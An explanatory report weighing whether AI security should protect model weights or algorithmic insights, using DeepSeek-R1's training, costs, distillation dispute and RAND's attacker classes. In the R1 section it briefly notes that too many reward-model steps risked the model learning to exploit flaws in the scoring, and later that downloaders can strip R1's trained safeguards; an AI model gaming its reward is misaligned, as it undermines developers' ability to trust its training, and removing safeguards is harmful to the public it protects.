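# Model weights or algorithmic insights: what AI security should protect after DeepSeek-R1

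## What are model weights and algorithmic insights, and how does stealing one differ from stealing the other?

A rival company or a foreign state might steal a leading AI developer's model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, or its algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design know-how that make its models better or cheaper. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model close to the best American ones, along with its weights and an account of its training. People then began to disagree about whether security should protect weights or insights first.

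### Weights, compute and kinds of model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, made of many simple processing units arranged in connected layers. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. During training, software feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights slightly when the network gets one wrong, so that it does better next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training on billions or trillions of examples. By the end, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights, knows the network's layout (its architecture) and has enough chips can run the model, a process called inference.

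Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Training has two stages. Pre-training builds a base model from enormous quantities of text and other data, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the base model for use through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good outputs. This second stage needs less compute but a lot of human labour. A training recipe is the full set of choices a developer makes in this process about data, the order of steps, settings and rewards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

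A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as R1 or Meta's Llama 4. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. They can also run it on their own or rented machines, which makes it harder for the developer to monitor misuse, according to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. An unreleased model is one that its developer uses or tests internally, or opens only to selected users.

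A developer can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can require little data. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly push the frontier forward. Exfiltration, by contrast, means moving protected data, such as the weight file, out of an organisation without authorisation.

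### What counts as an algorithmic insight

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, has written the main technical studies on model weights and algorithmic insights. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of algorithmic insights, describing them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems. It sorts them by when in a model's life they apply.

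Pretraining and training-time insights change what a developer trains or how. The "Chinchilla" result of 2022, for example, showed that many developers were training models that were too large on too little data for the compute they had. Post-training insights improve an existing base model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next stretch of text and the large model only checks it, which can cut the waiting time.

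The definition covers both the idea and the working implementation. It excludes compute, raw datasets, finished weights and common knowledge in the field, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. An insight that its holder has not published is an algorithmic secret.

Insights differ a great deal in how hard they are to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that matter for security:

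- Size. Someone can pass on a new prompt format or a tuning trick in a few sentences. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise.
- Access. A small research team can keep some techniques to itself, but engineers and technical staff across a company must know others in order to apply them. Each person who knows is another possible leak. Companies can reduce the number by compartmentalisation, that is, by dividing information so that each person or system reaches only the part it needs.
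- Medium. An insight may sit in source code, a design document, a slide for executives or a researcher's memory, and each calls for a different method of theft.
- Observability. Some training tricks leave no trace that an outsider could detect. Others are visible to any attentive user: once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, competitors know that such models work.

Two further properties affect how much a thief would want an insight. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives its holder an advantage, which can end when a better technique replaces it or somebody else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations stay valuable for only weeks and others for years.

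Even the most valuable insights can be compact. The transformer, the network design behind most current models, is a compact idea, and participants in a workshop that the RAND team held in May 2025 said that something like it could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A single insight also tends to exist in several forms. A training recipe may be in a code repository, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, so a company that locks down the repository still has to worry about the documents and about whom its researchers talk to.

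### What the thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model almost at once. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, describes weights as the developer's accumulated investment in compact, executable form, which a competitor could reuse, adapt or offer to its own customers at negligible extra cost. Theft is also a safety risk because many of the limits that developers place on their models are stored in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could remove those limits and redistribute an unrestricted version.

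The thief has only one model, though, and it will become outdated. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models of 2025 were about a year behind the best closed ones. That gap gives a rough idea of how long a stolen frontier model would stay better than the models anyone can download for free.

A stolen insight does not give the thief a model, but the thief can apply a better training method or a more efficient architecture to successive generations of models and adapt it to their own equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this kind of value generative. In their example, an adversary that obtained the core techniques of RLHF before researchers described them in public could have made every language model it was able to train much more usable, and the advantage would have compounded with each generation. For this reason they consider certain insights strategically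 more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. If one developer had a full year of such progress to itself, a rival would need about three times the compute to match its results. But the estimate covers the whole field, including published methods, so it is weak evidence of how much any particular secret is worth.

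The RLHF example applies only to someone able to train a model. A thief without compute, data and skilled engineers can do little with a pre-training recipe except sell it or give it to someone who has them, but could run stolen weights on rented chips. More people can therefore profit from stolen weights than can profit directly from a stolen recipe, and criminal groups are much more likely to benefit from the weights than from the recipe. Post-training and inference techniques are an exception because they often take few resources to apply, and a small team could use them to strengthen a base model it had downloaded legally.

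Weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so a thief who steals a model's weights may also learn something about how to build its successor. Stealing only an insight doesn't give the thief any of the weights.

### Why security work began with weights

Until 2024 the security debate was mostly about weights. In late 2023 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of information security, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time protecting "that one file", the model weights, which was about a terabyte in size. He said he worried more about a dangerous technology reaching irresponsible people than about losing intellectual property. A US executive order that autumn required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how they protected them.

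*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, May 2024) explains this priority most clearly. The first of its two reasons for singling out weights is risk. Weights combine everything that is expensive about a frontier model, including the compute, the training data and the algorithmic improvements. Reproducing them requires all of these, and the training costs reported at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal, and enough compute to run the model. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

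The second reason was feasibility. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing when someone copies them. Few tasks require reading the whole file, so a company can put it behind interfaces that let staff use the model but not copy it. Architecture is much smaller, so an engineer can memorize it, and many more people need to know it. Training data often come from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of them.

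This second argument for starting with weights depends on what a defender can achieve. It would hold even if ideas were worth more than weights, as long as nobody knew how to protect the ideas. RAND acknowledged that the confidentiality of architecture, data and source code was also crucial, but put it outside the study's scope.

William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat at the time that concern about leaking weights came "too late", because people already knew how to train models and free weights were everywhere. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, was not worried about the models of 2023 either, but he expected models to have significant national security importance within about two years and doubted that companies were on course to protect those. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked by early 2024.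 Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft up to December 2025. The two findings are compatible if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft, but neither covers thefts that the victim never noticed or never disclosed.

### A scale of attackers

The protection needed depends on the attacker, so RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same scale to algorithmic insights. The figures below are rough upper limits for each class.

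| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to sensitive resources | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
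| OC4 | 100, including intelligence and physical-operations specialists | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

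The leading cyber powers can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for the handful of targets they care about most. The classes are points on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of those below it.

OC3 is unusual in covering both a ten-person criminal team and a single employee with a grievance. The employee has far less money and technical skill but already has access to sensitive material. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. If an insight is small enough to remember, the employee may not need to copy anything to steal it.

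The 2024 study defined five security levels for weights, now known as WSL1 to WSL5, each meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which build on the weight levels. A company can choose different levels for the two. In their example, a developer aims for WSL4 on its weights but stays at ISL2 on its insights because it judges the weights to be the more likely target.

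## What did DeepSeek-R1 show about copying a leading AI model?

DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Both are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI kept o1's weights private and showed users only the final answer, not the reasoning. R1 nevertheless matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming.

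### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because its "mixture-of-experts" design sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek turned the base model into a reasoning model. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with long supplements on data, settings and cost.

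DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from its V3 base model using only reinforcement learning. Developers usually train a base model on worked examples first, but DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. It chose questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check, and had the model attempt each one 16 times. An attempt earned an accuracy reward if its final answer matched the reference or its code passed the tests, and an equally weighted format reward if it put the reasoning between designated markers. Neither people nor other models graded the reasoning itself.

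The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts in a group with one another. Attempt *i*, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm also caps the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. GRPO saves a lot of compute because it doesn't need the second network that PPO, an older standard method, uses to predict rewards, which is similar in size to the model being trained.

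Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of doing so. But it mixed Chinese and English within one answer, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 itself in four stages:

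1. It fine-tuned the V3 base on a few thousand readable examples. To make them, it collected correct answers from R1-Zero and had people and V3 rewrite the reasoning in a conversational style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning questions, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It sampled several answers to each of a large set of questions, kept only the correct ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these together with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other ordinary tasks.
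4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning and added reward models that scored answers for helpfulness and safety. It used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model risked learning to exploit flaws in the scoring.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It made them by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) on the 800,000 examples from stage three. The 32-billion-weight version solved 72.6% of AIME 2024. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen base model of the same size directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and that model solved 47.0%. Copying a stronger model's outputs thus worked better for a smaller model than repeating the reinforcement learning used to train the stronger one.

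The paper also describes failed experiments, which competitors can now skip. DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately and using the kind of tree search that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, but neither worked well at scale. Its first attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights also brought no meaningful gains, and it recommended that others start with larger models.

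### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, % solved | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems, % solved | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming, rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software, % solved | 49.2 | 48.9 |
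| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions, % correct | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages, % correct | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, % correct | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek found it hard to get access to o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's own scores for o1, and the test conditions may have differed. R1 did not simply memorise the answers to AIME 2024, since it also solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which came out after its training. o1 solved 80%. R1 was clearly weaker on factual knowledge, and it could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

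OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek may have needed less time than that, since it wrote in its December 2024 V3 report that it had already transferred reasoning ability from an R1-series model into V3. But OpenAI must have had its method for some time before September, so its technical lead was longer than four months.

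### What it cost

The $5.576 million figure that alarmed investors refers to V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to the V3 report, this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The hours are plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million for a model of this kind, but that estimate cannot verify DeepSeek's records. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can confirm the model's size but not the amount of text DeepSeek trained it on.

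DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 itself with the *Nature* paper. The total was $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour, and consists of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for training R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this is in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model. The total also excludes the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with a different type of chip.

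DeepSeek as a whole had spent far more. Amodei cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the company owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips, a mix of three types from the "Hopper" generation. He put their price at around $1 billion, some 180 times the V3 figure. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories, but added that the chip count was uncertain. Even if the estimate is too high by half, a company that already knows the method pays only for the final training run and avoids the cost of the failed experiments that went into developing it.

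### Was V3 a breakthrough or an expected step?

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the existing trend. AI companies regularly find ways to reach the same ability with less compute, and he guessed that together these cut the cost about fourfold each year. A model equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should therefore have cost a third or a quarter as much to train by early 2025. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind those models on the scaling curve, which relates training cost to ability, so training V3 for one eighth of their cost would have been on trend.

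Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier, cost "a few $10M's". Eight times V3's reported cost is about $45 million, which fits. The argument also holds at the slower rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used, roughly threefold a year, which lowers the expected ratio to six and the expected cost to about $33 million. The weak points are the factor of two, which is Amodei's own judgement, and the cost of Sonnet, which Anthropic has not given exactly. Amodei also runs a competitor and was arguing in the same essay for stricter controls on chip exports to China.

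*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which makes V3 look more exceptional. Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, eleven times as many hours as V3, for comparable or worse performance. But Meta had already released Llama's weights, so the comparison with Anthropic is a better measure of how far ahead American secrets were. In Amodei's summary, DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones that were seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

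Amodei thought R1 was less interesting than V3 as engineering because it "essentially replicates" o1. He explained that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and companies had spent little on it, so raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to produce huge gains. For a while, any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected this to end soon, as companies began spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on the same stage of training.

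### Rediscovery, published work or distillation

Much of what DeepSeek needed was public. Researchers had published PPO in 2017 and the prompting method that gets models to reason step by step in 2022. DeepSeek's own staff published GRPO in 2024, and V3 reused an architecture the company had tested in V2. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited DeepSeek with new ideas built on other people's work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Competitors also knew from o1-preview that long reasoning worked.

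The remaining step was to find a training recipe that worked at scale, and there is good evidence that a capable team could find one without inside knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* describes how the developers of Kimi k1.5, another Chinese model released at about the same time, also trained it to reason by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also ran a test with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed, so it could not have learned from o1's answers. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Its score was far below R1's, but the gain came from the training method and the questions alone.

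OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek "did some nice work" but had not made a research breakthrough, according to KrASIA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman weighs in on DeepSeek, says it did nice work*. He had a commercial reason to play down DeepSeek's work, but his remark is consistent with a rival catching up with ideas that OpenAI already had.

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models for distillation. BGR pointed out that this would have broken OpenAI's terms of service. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said on Fox Business that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. Lutz Finger, a technology investor who lectures at Cornell University, also thought this was likely, but he expected proof to be hard to find because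 distillation is easy to disguise, according to Value The Markets' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*.

In the documents that accompanied the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1's success did not depend on training on its rivals' output, according to Briefly's copy of the Scientific American article. They wrote that they had trained the V3 base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI. They also conceded that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

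That answer covers only the base model's pre-training. R1 also learned from part of V3's fine-tuning data, to which the statement about web pages and e-books does not apply. The case that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning in particular is weaker. OpenAI hid that reasoning from users, and R1-Zero's training rewards came from a program that checked answers, with no teacher model involved. If OpenAI's outputs helped R1, they most likely did so by making V3 a better starting point. The public evidence from 2025 shows that some OpenAI text reached V3 through the web, but not that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models deliberately or how much worse R1 would have been without that text.

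The dispute is not very important for a company deciding what to protect. Distillation works through the product a developer sells, so locking up the weight file does not stop it. Developers can only watch for suspicious use, limit what the model reveals, or keep the model off the market.

### What a thief would still have gained

Nobody in this dispute accused DeepSeek of stealing weights. Published methods, a strong base model, reinforcement learning and perhaps some distillation are enough to explain R1.

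Anyone could download R1 once it was released, and by September 2025 people had done so 10.9 million times. A criminal group or rival developer planning in February 2025 to steal the weights of o1 or a comparable model would have gained only the abilities that R1 lacked, and only for as long as R1 lacked them. That advantage was close to zero in mathematics and competitive programming. It was larger on factual questions and some coding tasks, but hardly enough to justify an operation on the scale of RAND's OC3 or OC4.

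The same holds for a thief who wants a model without safety limits. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of questions when it ran alone and to 8.5% when DeepSeek's filtering system screened the conversation. People who download the weights run R1 without that system unless they build one themselves, and they can also remove the safeguards trained into the model.

All of this depends on a free substitute being available. If a model can do something no downloadable model can, its weights are worth as much to a thief after R1 as before. This is especially true of unreleased models, whose outputs competitors cannot study or distil. If Amodei is right that reasoning was cheap to add only while companies were spending little on it, R1 also appeared at an unusually good time for imitators, and the four months between o1-preview and R1 are not good evidence of a frontier model's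 normal lead.

R1 is also weaker evidence for guarding ideas than it first appears. DeepSeek had published a training recipe that worked, so by February 2025 a thief had almost as little reason to steal o1's recipe as its weights. The case for protecting insights first must be based on insights that outsiders have not found yet.

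## Why did some conclude that ideas and researchers need protection first?

The argument for guarding ideas before weights is older than R1. In *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (Axios, March 2024), Andrew Grotto, who had worked on cybersecurity in the Obama and Trump White Houses, explained why AI companies attract spies. Someone who steals a chip manufacturer's secrets still has to find the resources to build the chips, he said, but AI is code, and "those innovations can be repurposed pretty rapidly".

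Three months later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length in Situational Awareness, a series of essays about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He wrote that algorithmic secrets needed security strong enough to stop a state years before weights did.

### The argument in six premises

In full, the argument runs as follows:

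1. Better methods are worth a great deal of computing power. Aschenbrenner thought that American secrets, if kept, could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call insights "force multipliers" for compute and data.
2. The leading companies have stopped publishing their best methods, so rivals who don't obtain them will fall behind. Aschenbrenner held this.
3. A method can improve every later model, while a stolen model only gets older. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues hold this. Amodei made a related point to ChinaTalk, a podcast on Chinese technology, soon after R1. Running a stolen model is not that difficult, he said, but using it to develop the next one is much harder because its developer optimised it for a different cluster of chips.
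4. Methods are small and many people know them, so they are easy to take. Aschenbrenner, Amodei, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues all hold this.
5. Researchers are already working out the methods behind the decisive models of the future, whose weights do not exist yet. Aschenbrenner held this.
6. Good security can keep methods secret. Aschenbrenner held this, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that companies can reduce the risk substantially.

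Only Aschenbrenner concluded that companies and governments should protect methods, and the people who know them, before weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights to secure, and Amodei has asked for government help in protecting both models and methods.

### Why Aschenbrenner put secrets first

Aschenbrenner's ranking depended on timing. He thought that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods used to build it, and that models worth a state's full effort to steal were still some years away. But companies were already developing the methods for those later models in 2024. He expected them to run out of new text to train on, a limit he called the data wall, and to get past it with reinforcement learning, synthetic data (training data produced by models) or self-play (a model improving by competing against itself). He thought a country without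 these methods would be stuck at the data wall, however many chips it had.

He also expected the gap between companies to widen. Until about 2022, researchers had published almost everything, so any company with enough money could build a fairly good model from public papers. By 2024 the leading companies had largely stopped publishing, and he thought academic researchers contributed surprisingly little to frontier progress. Reinforcement learning was one of the methods he wanted to keep from China. DeepSeek published a working recipe for it seven months later, and no one has shown that the recipe was stolen.

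Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that a Chinese company could offer any of them a fortune to move. He still thought the secrets could be protected. He guessed that only dozens of people at a company need the details of how to implement any one breakthrough, even if many more need to know the basic idea. A company could vet those dozens, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely.

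His precedent was quantitative trading, where firms make money from mathematical strategies. People in the business had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. The comparison is limited because an AI company, unlike a trading firm, sells the public a product that shows competitors what is possible.

He also used a story from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. In early 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly in Heidelberg. With no published result to check his against, the German project chose heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believed doomed it. Withholding Fermi's result may have had enormous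 consequences, but only because Bothe made an error that publishing it would have exposed.

Aschenbrenner expected model weights to become critical as AGI approached. He wanted companies to start preparing at once because he thought securing weights against states would take years.

### What others added after R1

Amodei made the best-known statement of this argument in March 2025, when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal such secrets, thought they might be succeeding, and asked the US government to help defend companies against industrial espionage.

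He did not explain the $100 million, but the scale is plausible. If a short piece of code halves the compute needed for a $200 million training run, it saves $100 million on that run. The saving recurs on the next run if the method still works, and grows if that run costs more. A thief would save as much only by training models on a similar scale.

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave the idea institutional backing when they rated some insights above any single model. Their example, DeepSeek, supports the claim that algorithms can offset a shortage of hardware, but it is not evidence that stealing algorithms is valuable.

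With R1, DeepSeek released weights and papers but not its training data or training code. In February 2025, a guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*) said that a model's quality depends mainly on the quality of its data and how the developer filters it. Training code determines how long training takes and how quickly researchers can experiment. Anyone trying to reproduce V3 without the data and code would therefore pay far more than its reported cost in chip time. This know-how is closer to what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mean by a large, complex insight than to Amodei's few lines of code, and it is harder to pass on in conversation.

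Other writers named ideas as a target but did not rank them above model weights. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, warned that the most advanced American AI research was "critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage" and called for the kind of protection given to military assets. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Lohn (2026) listed four things that China may want to steal, which were model weights, algorithms, chips and "tacit knowledge for training", meaning what experienced staff know how to do but have not written down.

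### If the lead is in people

Some commentators locate the advantage in people more than in any particular method. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, Li Yaqi, who studies US-China technology competition at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, described the American advantage as "institutionally American but demographically global". A speaker in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* similarly attributed DeepSeek's success to young researchers with little reputation to protect, and to an organisation flat enough that someone with an idea in the middle of the night didn't have to wait two weeks for chips to test it. A thief could not reproduce that kind of organisation by copying files from a server.

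If the advantage is in people, a government has two conflicting ways to protect it. One is to treat researchers as a possible route for theft. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring rules like those of the aerospace industry. He argued, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, that moving further ahead brings little benefit if China can steal the progress at any time and catch up. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Neither report gives evidence for the 90% beyond Coxon's own judgement.

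The other way is to keep researchers in the country. Researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States and Americans 37%, according to a count by the think tank MacroPolo cited by Antena 3. Three years earlier the shares were 27% and 31%. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* that the United States could squander its lead by driving such people out. If he is right, broad restrictions on hiring foreign nationals could make American companies lose more know-how than they protect. Checks on the few dozen people who know the details of a breakthrough, as Aschenbrenner proposed, would do less damage than a rule based on nationality.

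### How much compute is a lead in methods worth?

The usual way to put a number on a lead in methods is to ask how much extra compute a rival would need to make up for it. The answer depends on how quickly methods improve. The estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who gathered results for 231 models on three standard collections of text. Each result measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They fitted the error L to the formula

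L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

where N_eff is the model's "effective" number of weights, D_eff is its effective amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. To get the effective figures, they multiplied the real ones by factors that grow exponentially with the model's publication date. A newer model therefore counts as larger, and as having seen more data, than an older one of the same real size. The speed of that growth measures progress in methods. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times data, so the two growth rates together give one for compute.

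The result was a halving time of 8.4 months, or about eight. A lead of *t* months is then worth a multiple of

2^(t/8)

in compute. For a year's lead this is 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

Other estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ. Amodei repeated his figure of fourfold a year at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the innovations, and their results imply only about 2.1-fold a year. The table shows what a lead is worth at each rate.

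| Length of lead | At 2.1-fold a year | At one halving every eight months | At fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 6.5 months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 months | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 years | 4.4 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 4 years | 19 | 64 | 256 |

R1 came out four months after o1-preview. Later estimates of the American lead are longer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests and quotes David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites experts who put it at seven to ten months. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he could not imagine a lead of more than about two years.

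Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls had raised the cost of compute for Chinese companies perhaps threefold, and complained that the United States was meanwhile leaking secrets worth just as much. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a lead of nearly 13 months cuts it to a third. At Amodei's rate that takes nine and a half months, and at the rate of Gundlach and colleagues almost 18. Aschenbrenner's comparison therefore works for a lead of about a year. People have estimated the lead at six to ten months, which at the central rate of eight months cuts compute needs by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4, somewhat less than his figure for the chip controls.

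Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 to 100 times needs a much longer lead. At one halving every eight months, a tenfold advantage takes 27 months and a hundredfold advantage takes 53. On the trend he used, about 3.2-fold a year, they take two and four years. He also counted gains from better use of finished models, which would shorten the time needed. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, so the larger figures describe a lead he hoped security would create, rather than what a thief could take in 2024.

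Disadvantages in chips and methods also multiply. A Chinese company that pays three times as much for compute and is a year behind in methods, a 2.8-fold disadvantage, gets about one eighth of the useful compute for its money (3 × 2.8 = 8.4). If it steals a year's worth of methods, the disadvantage shrinks to threefold. That calculation assumes it can buy as many chips as it can pay for. Amodei argued that export controls limit the number of chips, because smugglers may manage tens of thousands but not the millions that companies will use for future models. If he is right, the controls hinder Chinese companies more than a threefold price suggests.

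### How far to trust the estimate

The eight-month figure is based on models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warn that their method is unreliable over short periods and for individual innovations, which are what a security team would most want to measure.

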